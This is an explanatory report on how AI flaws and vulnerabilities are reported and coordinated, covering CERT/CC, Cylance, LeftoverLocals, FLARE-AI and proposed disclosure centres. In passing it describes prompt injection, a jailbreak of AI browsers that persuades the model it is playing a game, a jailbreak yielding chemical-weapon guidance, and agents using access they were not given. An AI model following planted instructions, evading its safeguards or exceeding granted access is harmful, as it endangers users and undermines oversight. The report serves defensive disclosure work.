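There is little public evidence so far of what Gold Eagle has achieved. The White House said at the launch that the programme was already receiving and ranking reports, but the government doesn't appear to have published how many reports the programme has handled or how many fixes followed. Zorz's account of the PHP response, the largest test since the launch, mentions CISA and other government bodies but not Gold Eagle. Moussouris had urged the government to measure repair times before the programme began, so that people could later tell whether it had helped.

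### Faster escalation to a centre with the same staff

Under Anthropic's new policy, a coordinator hears sooner about a maintainer who hasn't responded, but has less time before publication. A high or critical flaw referred after 15 days will leave 15 days until the deadline, whereas the old policy left 60 days for a case referred after 30. CERT/CC usually circulates a draft warning one or two weeks before it publishes, so it would have to start writing almost at once. Under the earlier assumptions, if CERT/CC took a week to find the downstream vendors, only about 17% of them would have a fix ready in time.

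Escalating a report after 15 days without a reply fits CERT/CC's practice, since it treats about two weeks of silence as a reason to take a case. But cutting the wait from 30 days to 15 also sends it cases that finders and maintainers might have resolved on their own. Suppose a finder sends 20 reports a week to different projects, half of the maintainers reply within 15 days, and half of the rest reply in the next 15. Escalating after 30 days sends the centre five cases a week, while escalating after 15 sends it ten.

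Now suppose the centre can handle 15 cases a week and already receives eight from other people. With the slower rule, it gets 13 a week in total and can keep up. With the faster rule, it gets 18, so the queue grows by three a week. If staff take cases in order, new arrivals will wait more than 15 days after about 11 weeks. From then on, Anthropic's deadline for a high-severity flaw will pass before anyone opens the case. After a year, 156 cases will be waiting, and a new one will take more than ten weeks to reach an analyst.

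A centre would handle urgent cases first and turn more of the others away, as CERT/CC already does. A finder could then follow its escalation policy and the maintainer would still get no help. Centres could receive many reports. By November, maintainers had not acknowledged 1,452 of Anthropic's reports, or 29%. Some of those reports were new, and some maintainers fix flaws without replying, so Anthropic wouldn't necessarily send them all to a centre.

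Grouping the reports by project would help, because a coordinator who finds one working contact can pass on all of a project's reports together. Anthropic has sent an average of between seven and eight reports per project, so at that average the 1,452 unanswered reports would cover about 190 projects. AI companies could also pay for more coordinators, though CERT/CC's trouble over fees in the early 2000s suggests they shouldn't get early warnings about other finders' reports in return.

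## How flaws in AI systems differ, and how CERT/CC has handled them

PHP2Shell was an ordinary software bug that AI systems helped to uncover. AI products contain ordinary bugs too. A chatbot company has web servers, customer accounts and programming libraries, and a bug in any of them can go through the usual disclosure process. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) calls reports of such bugs "infrastructure reports". Its examples include CVE IDs for bugs in TensorFlow and PyTorch, two popular toolkits for building AI models.

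Unwanted behaviour by the model itself is harder to deal with. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from patterns in data, not from rules a programmer wrote. It can classify a malicious file as safe, or rank one group of job applicants unfairly low, even when all the code around it works as intended.

Some flaws could count as either. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text that a chatbot will read, and the chatbot follows them. This may matter little if the chatbot can only chat, but a great deal if it can open the user's email. According to Cattell and colleagues, Microsoft's AI bounty excludes prompt injections unless they reach another user's privileged information.

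### An AI flaw at each step of a case

Suppose a pharmacy chain's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in 2% of its replies to a certain kind of question. The chain built the chatbot on an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. A researcher notices the problem and wants to report it.

The first difficulty is deciding whether a pharmacy chatbot's bad medical advice counts as a vulnerability. MITRE's definition for the CVE programme requires a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a component's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and nobody has attacked the chatbot. CERT/CC's broader definition, which *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) adopts, covers any conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of a security policy, even an unwritten one. It is debatable whether a pharmacy has an unwritten security policy against bad medical advice.

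AI vendors may not want vulnerability reports. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) classed 39% of vendors as restrictive because they dismissed AI-related reports or had no way to receive them. Another 44% had policies that didn't mention AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) suggests that some organisations may prefer not to learn about vulnerabilities in their AI systems.

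If the pharmacy accepts the report, its staff will try to reproduce the flaw. The router in the earlier example opens its settings page without a password every time. The chatbot gives a safe answer 98% of the time, so a few safe answers are weak evidence that the flaw is absent. If replies are independent and a share *p* of them are dangerous, the chance of seeing no dangerous reply in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

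| Share of replies that are dangerous | Chance that 20 tries show nothing wrong | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing a dangerous reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

An engineer who asks the question 20 times will therefore probably conclude that the researcher was wrong. A useful report has to include the number of attempts and how often the model failed. The engineer may also be testing a different model from the one the researcher used. Cattell and colleagues point out that companies often update hosted models without showing users a version number, and that a model's behaviour can change from day to day.

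A laboratory demonstration may also exaggerate the danger of a flaw. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that many attacks on machine learning do not account for practical obstacles such as changing light or noisy data. It recommends that people who disclose these flaws try harder to supply a working exploit.

Next, someone has to take responsibility for the repair. The fault could lie in the open model, in the pharmacy's instructions to it, or in the lack of a filter to catch dangerous doses. *Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between ordinary vulnerability disclosure and AI security, lists getting the right organisation to take responsibility for a flaw as a problem that still needs complex solutions.

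A coordinator would then look for other affected vendors. In the router case, it can in principle trace every manufacturer that bought the faulty component. It could also look for other products built on the pharmacy's open model. But a competitor's model may give the same bad advice without sharing any code, perhaps because the two companies trained on similar data. Supply-chain records would not show this, so somebody has to test each product. Testing ten chatbots 149 times each means reading 1,490 replies, preferably with a pharmacist's help.

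Lauren McIlvenny, technical director of threat analysis at the Software Engineering Institute, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that a reporter might spot a problem in one model but isn't "looking across all the vendors" for the same weakness.

The repair may also be incomplete. A programmer can add the missing password check to the router, but the pharmacy may have to retrain the model, change its design or stop answering questions about doses. Retraining might make dangerous replies less frequent without ending them. To be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below 0.1%, the pharmacy would need 2,995 test replies with none dangerous, and the result would apply only to the kinds of question it tested. The flaw can also return when the company next retrains the model.

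This makes it harder to decide when to publish, because there may never be a complete fix to wait for. The company running a hosted model can at least update it for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model can release a better version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Those copies may be even harder to replace than old routers that nobody updates, because a business that has adapted the model would have to repeat that work on the new version.

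Finally, the flaw may not get a CVE ID. As of September 2022, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* listed only one known entry in the US National Vulnerability Database for a flaw in a machine-learning model, which was Proofpoint's spam filter. Cattell and colleagues counted two in 2024, but the second was close to an ordinary bug because it let attackers run code remotely. These counts are old and leave out bugs in toolkits such as TensorFlow, so they show that model behaviour seldom got an ID at the time but don't measure how many flaws AI products had.

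### The Cylance malware detector

CERT/CC dealt with a case of unwanted model behaviour in 2019. Cylance sold antivirus software that used a neural network to sort harmful files from harmless ones. On 18 July, the security company Skylight Cyber published a way to alter harmful files so that the product usually classified them as harmless.

Cylance says it learned of the flaw that same day, so it had no time to prepare a fix before the flaw became public. By 21 July, it had a patch that installed automatically on customers' machines. CERT/CC published *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) on 1 August, and CISA's *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019) referred users to it. Because the flaw was already public, CERT/CC had no disclosure to coordinate and instead contributed an independent explanation two weeks after the news.

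One company reported that the method worked on about 85% of the malicious files tested, while Cylance got 50% in its own tests. CERT/CC concluded that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. Even at 50%, an attacker with five altered files would have a 97% chance of getting at least one past the product, if the results were independent.

Cylance also stated that it had "fully remediated" the vulnerability. CERT/CC published the statement but did not endorse it. CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder to find, but thought attackers could almost certainly still fool the model. It based this on the model's resemblance to neural networks that researchers had fooled in other fields, such as facial recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence specific to files. It therefore advised customers to add other checks, for instance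 on their email servers, which would be useful even if the patch was not enough.

CERT/CC warned that the same approach would probably work against other security products that relied on machine learning. Skylight thought so too, according to SecurityWeek. But CERT/CC listed only Cylance as a vendor and gave other makers of such products general advice. For the Mac file-name flaw, by contrast, it wrote to other projects that might have made the same mistake. Private warnings would have achieved less in the Cylance case because the method was already public. Still, customers of rival products never learned whether those products were affected.

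The Cylance flaw received neither a CVE ID nor a severity score, and CERT/CC gave no reason. The Proofpoint spam filter's flaw has a CVE ID numbered for the same year, so a machine-learning flaw could evidently get one. The Software Engineering Institute's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) still treated what would happen if such flaws were given IDs as an open question. The omission probably did Cylance's customers little harm, since the patch installed automatically. Such an omission would matter more for a flaw that customers had to find and fix on their own machines.

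### LeftoverLocals

LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some graphics processors (GPUs), was a much more conventional case, though it mattered for AI because GPUs do most of the calculation for large models. In 2023, Tyler Sorensen of the security company Trail of Bits found that the affected GPUs left one program's data in fast memory where another program could read it. The researchers tested 11 devices from seven GPU makers. On one AMD processor, they recovered enough data to reconstruct a chatbot's replies to another user of the same machine (Trail of Bits, *LeftoverLocals*, 2024).

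CERT/CC's disclosure effort began on 11 September 2023, according to SC Media. It published its note 127 days later, on 16 January 2024, after almost three times its usual 45 days. The table shows the position at publication, based on the accounts by Trail of Bits and CERT/CC.

| Vendor | Response | State of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | First replied on 13 January, after several attempts through CERT/CC | Fixed in the M3 and A17 chips; a MacBook Air with an M2 chip still had it on 10 January |
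| AMD | Confirmed the flaw | Not fixed; AMD was still considering what to do |
| Qualcomm | Supplied a patch | Fixed on some devices, with others possibly still affected |
| Imagination | Supplied a fix | Available to its customers since December 2023 |
| NVIDIA and Arm | Investigated | Both said their products were not affected |
| Intel | Did not reply to Trail of Bits | Not present on the Intel hardware tested |
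| Microsoft | Called the behaviour "by design" | Closed the case |

AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes the company's eventual response, a new operating mode that stops programs from using the GPU at the same time and clears data between them.

A single ID, CVE-2023-4969, covered the flaw in all the affected products. Researchers could test each GPU and tell clearly whether it had the flaw, and vendors could fix it in firmware or in new chips. Apple answered three days before publication, and CERT/CC expected a full solution to need cooperation between hardware makers, software libraries, programmers and standards bodies. These difficulties would have been familiar from Meltdown or Trojan Source.

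The vendor list again had gaps. In the machine-readable version, CERT/CC marks five vendors as affected and six as not affected. A twelfth, Google, has neither label, because CERT/CC supports only those two in this format. Qualcomm, one of the main makers of phone chips, is missing from the list, although CERT/CC names it in the text as affected. A company that checked its suppliers against the list automatically would have missed it. CERT/CC lists Microsoft as "not affected", which is lenient given that Microsoft replied that the behaviour was by design.

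LeftoverLocals is good evidence that existing coordination can handle bugs in the hardware that AI runs on. It is little evidence that coordination can handle a case like the pharmacy's chatbot, where the vendors might not even agree that there was a flaw.

### A response team for AI

While CERT/CC was coordinating the disclosure of LeftoverLocals, its parent institute was setting up the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT). The team began partial operations in August 2023 and was fully running by October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. The Software Engineering Institute (2023) announced it on 28 November.

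The AI Security Incident Response Team analyses and responds to threats and security incidents involving AI, and researches ways to reduce vulnerabilities. Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, said the team would cover all sorts of AI systems, with priority for critical infrastructure and defence. People report AI vulnerabilities to the team through CERT/CC's existing form, so they don't have to work out which team should handle a flaw.

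McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill described a narrower focus at the 2024 RSA Conference, a large security industry event. They said the team dealt with vulnerabilities of interest to defence and national security organisations. These included traditional software bugs, weaknesses that let someone fool a model, and flaws that allow attacks combining the two. The Cylance case would fit this focus, but the pharmacy's chatbot probably would not.

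The institute's staff have drawn lessons from this work in two places. Householder and colleagues documented lessons from coordinating machine-learning vulnerabilities in a 2024 paper, which *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on a newer reporting form, cites as an extension of ordinary disclosure practice to AI. McIlvenny and Touhill gave eight from the response team's first six months in their talk:

1. AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities.
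2. They occur throughout the whole system.
3. Cybersecurity processes are mature and should keep evolving to support AI.
4. AI systems differ from traditional IT in several ways.
5. Their complexity makes it harder to sort reports, diagnose faults and fix them.
6. The tools for identifying vulnerabilities aren't good enough yet.
7. AI developers need their own training in secure development.
8. Attacking a system to test it throughout development can reveal serious weaknesses early.

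LeftoverLocals supports the first two lessons, since a flaw in a chip exposed a chatbot's replies. The first lesson applies less well to model behaviour, and it also suits a security institute that wants AI developers to adopt its methods. The fourth and fifth lessons count against it, and the Cylance case supports them. CERT/CC could use its normal format for the warning, but it couldn't tell customers that the patch had solved the problem.

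The sixth lesson is the most out of date. AI models now find thousands of bugs in ordinary software and can presumably search the code around an AI model as well, but that doesn't mean they can recognise dangerous medical advice or an unfair hiring decision. The third lesson has led to a change in VINCE, which can now receive reports submitted through FLARE-AI. AISIRT and CERT/CC staff review these reports together and, where appropriate, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and vendors. McIlvenny says they can issue CVE IDs and vulnerability notes for these flaws and check whether other platforms have the same flaws.

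It is unclear how often the team has done this. Carnegie Mellon's two articles and the report of the 2024 talk don't give a number of cases, and CERT/CC's LeftoverLocals note doesn't mention the team. The team may well have contributed to cases without credit.

### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed a separate process for reports that a security team might turn away. Cattell belongs to AI Village, a community that organises public tests of AI systems, and the other two work at Hugging Face. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. Such behaviour can include bias and other harms that no attacker caused.

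The vendor states the model's intended purpose and scope in an extended model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it works. One example is a malware detector whose card gives a miss rate of 10%, so it should miss about 1,000 of every 10,000 malicious files. A reporter who sends in 50 missed files has therefore shown nothing new, even though all 50 mistakes are real. A simple way to make the detector miss half of all malicious files would be a flaw, unless the card had already excluded that weakness.

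A report would go through these steps:

1. The reporter submits sample inputs and outputs, and explains how they contradict the card.
2. The vendor checks that the samples support the claim.
3. The vendor decides whether the behaviour is within scope and violates the model's intent. It can also reject the samples as unrepresentative or ask for more data.
4. If the vendor rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine the vendor's confidential data in private.
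5. If the panel agrees with the reporter, it recognises the flaw and the vendor starts work on it.

The system would store the samples and rerun them periodically, in case retraining brought the flaw back. Accepted flaws would get public identifiers similar to CVE IDs.

The appeal is the main departure from CERT/CC's practice. CERT/CC can publish its own comment below a vendor's denial, as it could have done if Cylance had rejected Skylight's findings altogether, but readers must then decide whom to believe. A panel that had seen the vendor's data could settle the dispute. Cattell and colleagues concede that taking sole authority away from the vendor is a significant change. They also say that vendors would have to implement the system, so a company that expected to lose appeals might never join.

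Another problem with relying on model cards is that vendors write them. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's detailed card for Llama 2 with Mistral's sparse card for a base model meant for use inside other systems. A sparse card gives people reporting flaws little to hold the vendor to, so a vendor that documents its model carefully could end up with more confirmed flaws than its less open competitors. Bug bounties already suffer from narrow scopes for a similar reason. The proposal partly addresses this with a "common use" clause. Once enough people used a model for medical questions, for example, dangerous answers would become reportable even if the card never mentioned medicine. The proposal does not specify how many people would be enough.

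The panel's workload is also uncertain. Cattell and colleagues expect reporters and vendors to settle most cases themselves, as they do with CVE IDs. Anthropic sent about 5,000 reports to software maintainers in its first year. If there were that many reports each year and reporters appealed 5% of them, the panel would have 250 cases a year, or about five a week. Disputes over bias could raise that share, because the two sides may disagree about what is fair even when they agree on the data.

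Cattell and colleagues planned a trial at DEF CON 32, a 2024 hacker convention. Participants would receive a model card, use testing software from the UK AI Safety Institute to prepare statistically valid reports, and take disputes to independent experts. An event like this can test the report format and the appeals process, but not whether several competing vendors would fix the same flaw over the following months.

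### Can a security centre judge bias?

A security analyst can test whether a GPU leaks memory but has no special expertise in deciding whether a hiring model is unfair. Suppose a company promises that its model will shortlist equal shares of male and female applicants, and that it will shortlist exactly those who pass a skills test. If 40% of the men and 50% of the women pass, the model cannot meet both promises. Deciding which promise matters more requires knowledge of employment law and a view of what is fair.

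Content moderation is harder still. Cattell and colleagues cite Facebook's systems for detecting hate speech, spam and harassment, which combine AI models, human reviewers and a complicated rulebook. An outsider can collect decisions that look damning but are within the normal error rate. The company can also dismiss a valid complaint with statistics that nobody else can check. A centre that believed the wrong side could damage trust in a working system or help to hide a faulty one.

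This is a strong reason for CERT/CC not to rule on such complaints, but a weaker reason not to pass them on. Its coordinators already consult outside experts when they lack the knowledge themselves. In the pharmacy case, they could find other companies that use the same model and negotiate a publication date while pharmacists judged the doses.

Publication would still be difficult, because CERT/CC would have to decide which vendors to list as "affected" by a behaviour that all their models might show occasionally. It would also need a way to rank the chatbot's behaviour against, say, a security flaw in a hospital's network, and its severity scale was designed for security flaws. Cattell and colleagues suggest that the outside experts whom governments already want for AI audits could serve on the appeals panel. Those experts would be better placed than CERT/CC to judge bias, but they might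 lack its contacts at other vendors or its experience of getting competitors to act together.

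## Where AI flaws can be reported today

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI model can report it in many places, but few of them share reports with each other. In *FLARE-AI*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues compare 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security organisations and public databases of AI failures. They also built a tool, also called FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), that turns one form into a report for several recipients. Two of the 18 authors work at CERT/CC's parent institute.

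The paper uses "flaw" for anything that lets a system violate a written or implied policy on safety, security or unwanted effects. An incident has already caused harm. Safety engineers tend to call a condition that may lead to an incident a hazard, while security specialists tend to call it a vulnerability.

### Twelve reporting systems

| System | What it accepts | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports | Route to publication | Sharing or coordination |
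|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HackerOne form | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI bounty | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's content form | Safety incidents in its own systems | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's Bugcrowd form | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 4 | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
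| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA's incident form | Security incidents in any system | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | Incidents in any system | 15 | 53 | No | No | Yes |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Vulnerabilities and hazards in any system | 6 | 13–19 | No | Yes | No |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bounty platform | Vulnerabilities, hazards and previously reported incidents | 9 | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
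| AI Incident Database | All three types, in any system | 7 | 19 | Yes | Yes | No |
| AIAAIC, an independent record of AI controversies | All three types, in any system | 9 | 10 | No | Yes | No |
| OECD's reporting framework | All three types, in any system | 7 | 29 | No | Yes | Yes |

Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Nine offer a way to publish, and eight have some process for sharing reports or coordinating disclosure. Their forms range from seven to 53 fields.

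The count of eight probably overstates how common coordination is. Three of the eight systems belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the researchers found little evidence that AI developers publish reports or share them with competitors. A "yes" for one of these companies may mean only that it has a disclosure policy. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has not opened its framework to the public, though some governments use it to share information internally. The researchers also chose prominent systems and last checked the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so these proportions don't describe every AI company.

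An entry in the public databases can help researchers spot a pattern, but unlike a report to a company's security desk, it doesn't give the company private time to prepare a fix. Editors at the AI Incident Database (2026) compile entries from news coverage, and the database had reached Incident 1618 by the cutoff for its May-to-July roundup. One editor told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents, and that people don't submit all of those to the database.

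### Why one flaw needs several reports

Around the start of July 2026, the security company LayerX disclosed a way to trick several AI web browsers, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, into ignoring their safety rules, for example by persuading the model behind the browser that it was playing a game. LayerX says the companies have fixed the problem (Knight, 2026, *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*).

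A finder with a flaw like this can't rely on one company to warn the other. Each of the four company forms in the survey accepts reports only about that company's systems, and a company has little commercial reason to help a rival. The finder also can't just copy the first report into the next form, because the forms have different fields and categories. Reporting the same vulnerability to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI's Bugcrowd programme and CERT/CC means completing at least 30 required fields across four forms, or up to 68 if the finder answers everything.

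*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. The paper gives no measurements, but the field counts make the estimate believable. A finder who can't spare a day may tell only one company.

In principle, the finder could ask CERT/CC to tell the others. But the researchers found that AI researchers were less likely than software security experts to know about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE, and many didn't know how to report to OpenAI or Anthropic either. Even a finder who knows where to report may struggle to tell whether a flaw is in scope. Google, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its AI bounty, and it takes reports of content violations elsewhere.

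### What the experts wanted

Between June and August 2025, the researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers, six for incident databases and four for coordination bodies. The rest came from AI safety groups, bug bounty platforms and policy organisations. The experts commented on early versions of the tool, and some security researchers used a prototype to report real flaws they had already found.

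People who receive reports wanted more detail than those who write them wanted to give. The model's name alone doesn't tell an engineer where to look, because a developer may offer the same model through a website, a programming interface and another company's product. Security researchers warned that long forms would discourage people from reporting. Coordinators wanted to know whether the reporter had gone public or planned to do so soon, because that affects how urgently they must act. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms collected this information.

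Academics pointed out that some flaws, such as a chatbot flattering its users, look minor in one conversation but serious across a whole society. The tool therefore rates severity separately for individuals and for society.

The consultation is good evidence of practical problems with the forms, but weaker evidence of how widespread each opinion is, because the paper summarises each group's views without counting how many participants held each one. Most of the organisations were North American or European, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

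### A report about flour

Suppose a researcher notices that chatbots from three companies sometimes double the flour when they convert a recipe from cups to grams. In 200 attempts with each chatbot, the mistake appears about four times. The researcher opens FLARE-AI and starts with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

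If the person answers "yes" to the third question, the tool stops the report and directs them to the appropriate authorities, because possessing or sending such material can be a crime even for someone trying to report it. Of the 12 systems surveyed, only the AI Incident Database offered guidance on this.

The flour researcher answers "no" to all three. The four possible combinations of answers to the first two questions appear to match the tool's four types of report. The flour mistake is a hazard because both of those answers are "no". It would be a vulnerability if someone could misuse the flaw but nobody had yet been harmed. A flaw that had already caused harm would be a security incident if an attacker was involved and a real-world incident otherwise.

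These answers determine which fields appear next. The researcher doesn't see the fields about an attacker's resources and aims, for instance. Six fields are compulsory, out of a maximum of 30. The researcher selects the three chatbots and describes the mistake, and can choose "unknown" for a detail such as the model version. Contact details are optional.

The researcher can also add steps to reproduce the flaw, along with statistical evidence, in this case the four mistakes in 200 attempts. As with the pharmacy chatbot, engineers need that count to know how many times to test.

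The tool then produces a file in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that other software can read. It also produces a JSON-LD version, which links related items, such as a model and its developer. Recipients could import either file into their own systems. The tool can also convert a report to the format CERT/CC uses.

In the final step, the tool suggests recipients based on the report's contents. The researcher can keep the three developers, add an incident database or CERT/CC, or download the file without sending it. The paper describes a choice of dozens of recipients, but the demonstration that Zhu and colleagues launched on 1 July 2026 delivered reports to only a few organisations. The researcher would get a list of other suitable recipients and have to contact them.

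### What the tool leaves undone

FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default. This gives intruders less to steal than a central database of unfixed flaws would, a danger the researchers recognise. But without stored reports, the tool can't show that many other people have already reported the same flaw. Security researchers in the consultation had warned that near-identical reports could flood the system and suggested detecting similar ones automatically. The paper's list of major changes made after the consultation doesn't include automatic detection.

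The tool also doesn't check whether a report is true. The paper's sample report lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected model but describes an attack that extracted parts of two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. Both details would lead to the right company, but an engineer might start by testing the wrong model. A coordinator who read the report could ask the sender which model was affected.

A reporter can state when they plan to publish, but the tool doesn't set an embargo or coordinate a date among the recipients. One browser company could announce its fix for the LayerX flaw while another was still testing, even if both received the report on the same day. The paper describes a safeguard in which databases would receive only public information, while developers would receive the technical details. Even so, attackers might learn where to look from a public entry about an unfixed flaw.

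The reporter must also decide whether to tell the developer about a flaw privately before publishing it. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, gives developers advance notice of a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to cause real harm, and a specific fix is feasible. Transluce puts most of the behaviour it studies in a separate category from security vulnerabilities. By this test, the browser trick probably calls for private notice and the flour mistake doesn't.

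FLARE-AI also doesn't look for other affected products or publish warnings, so it can handle intake and routing for a coordination centre, but the centre's staff still have to do the coordinating. The researchers leave flaws that spread through fine-tuned models, programming interfaces or shared training data to future development. For example, a report to the developer of the open model behind the pharmacy chatbot might never reach the pharmacy, or any other business using the same model.

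Sending a report through FLARE-AI doesn't satisfy a legal duty to report. The researchers point out that the tool doesn't prepare submissions for regulators such as the EU AI Office, though some recipients may forward reports to the authorities. They also warn that large companies may find it easier than small developers to connect their systems to the tool.

### The connection to VINCE

VINCE is one of the few confirmed destinations for AI flaw reports. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the connection to it was built by Gregory Strom, a software engineer at the Software Engineering Institute and one of the paper's authors.

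That account predates VINCE-NT. French and Poireault don't mention FLARE-AI in their coverage of the launch, and neither CISA nor CERT/CC appears to have announced a change to the connection. FLARE-AI reports probably still go to CERT/CC through the original VINCE, since CERT/CC's website still linked to it in November. If so, a report sent to CERT/CC through FLARE-AI won't automatically appear in CISA's new system.

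Connecting FLARE-AI to VINCE-NT should be feasible, because FLARE-AI was designed to work with the CVE and CSAF formats that VINCE-NT now follows more closely. But CISA may not want all the reports, since according to French it describes VINCE-NT as a tool for handling "vulnerabilities which may receive a CVE ID". A browser that attacks a website on a stranger's instructions might qualify, but a chatbot that doubles the flour in a recipe would not.

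### Does it help?

There is no published evidence yet that FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws or companies to fix them faster. The researchers leave its effects on reporting rates, the sorting of reports and coordination to future studies. The sessions with security researchers helped remove confusing wording and add missing options but didn't compare the finished tool with existing forms. Nobody appears to have published usage figures since the July launch, so it isn't known how many reports people have sent or how many reached a second company.

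The tool could also increase the recipients' workload. Suppose 100 people each find a different flaw and, because FLARE-AI makes it easy, report it to three companies and CERT/CC instead of to just one company. The recipients then get 400 reports about 100 flaws. Some of the extra reports will alert companies that would otherwise have heard nothing, which is the purpose of the tool. Others will go to companies whose products don't have the flaw but who still have to check. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that such schemes can struggle with a flood of minor reports and need the backing of credible organisations.

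The number of reporting systems may keep growing. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation presented SAFE, a platform for sharing AI incidents and near misses (Antipov, 2026, *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*). A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June would require NIST, the government's standards agency, to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database of them. Knight reports that members of the FLARE-AI group were consulted on the bill. Shared standards would help if they let a finder submit the same report to every system. Without them, finders could have to fill in separate forms for SAFE and the government database.

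## What a coordination body for AI flaws would need

FLARE-AI leaves coordination to others, and some of its developers had already proposed an organisation to do it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, called for a Disclosure Coordination Center for AI.

### The proposals

Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the centre as a public clearinghouse for known flaws and developers' efforts to fix them. The main argument for it is that AI flaws often transfer between systems with similar training data or designs. In April 2025, the team was discussing a pilot with partners. FLARE-AI has since provided the standard report form that the paper also called for, but no centre appears to have opened.

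Unfixed flaws can't safely go on a public list, so the centre would also need a private channel. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes one in which organisations subscribe to tags and receive the matching reports. Meta might subscribe to "Llama 3.3", one of its models, and a government agency to "Impacts: Cybersecurity".

A narrower proposal concerns jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) propose an independent clearinghouse, with CERT/CC as the precedent. It would take reports all year, grade them against a common standard, and tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from a fund the companies provide,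 and release figures on how long each company took to fix its models.

Both of them look for jailbreaks professionally, so they would benefit from such a body, but they also know the problem first-hand. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, evidence that a jailbreak had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

The shared bounty fund is a useful addition to CERT/CC's model. If the companies could agree on how much each would pay, it would remove the incentive, seen in the Trojan Source disclosure, to delay contacting a centre.

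SAFE, the Linux Foundation's draft scheme, mostly concerns incidents involving AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers by themselves. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that members would share incidents and near misses in confidence, notify affected organisations and turn the lessons into guidance. Jacob Krell of security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that when an agent uses access it shouldn't have, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. SAFE would help companies learn from such events, but its draft principles don't include an embargo or a joint publication date.

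### Which flaws it would take

The proposals differ widely in scope. The Stanford article's examples of AI flaws include invented facts and racial bias in medical imaging, whereas Barton-Cooper and Gleave cover only jailbreaks. A centre that accepted reports of every kind of flaw would soon receive more than it could answer.

One workable rule would be to accept a flaw if it could cause serious harm and probably affects several companies, or if the only affected company hasn't replied. The pharmacy chatbot's dangerous doses would qualify, even though no attacker is involved. The centre would refer the flour mistake to a public database. But a reporter has often tested only one model, so staff would have to try others before applying the rule.

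The centre should also accept flaws that a vendor has already admitted. Cattell and colleagues would let a vendor exclude known problems that it cannot or does not intend to fix in the next year. That exclusion is reasonable for deciding whether the vendor broke a promise, but customers especially need to be warned about flaws that nobody is going to fix.

Ranking the cases requires a severity scale. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has published one for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. A centre would need equivalents for medical advice, chemistry and other fields, and people qualified to apply them.

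### Contacts and access to models

Many AI companies have no suitable channel for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a specific way to report jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who are well connected, had to write to people they knew. A centre would need named contacts for both security and model safety at each developer, so that neither team leaves the flaw to the other.

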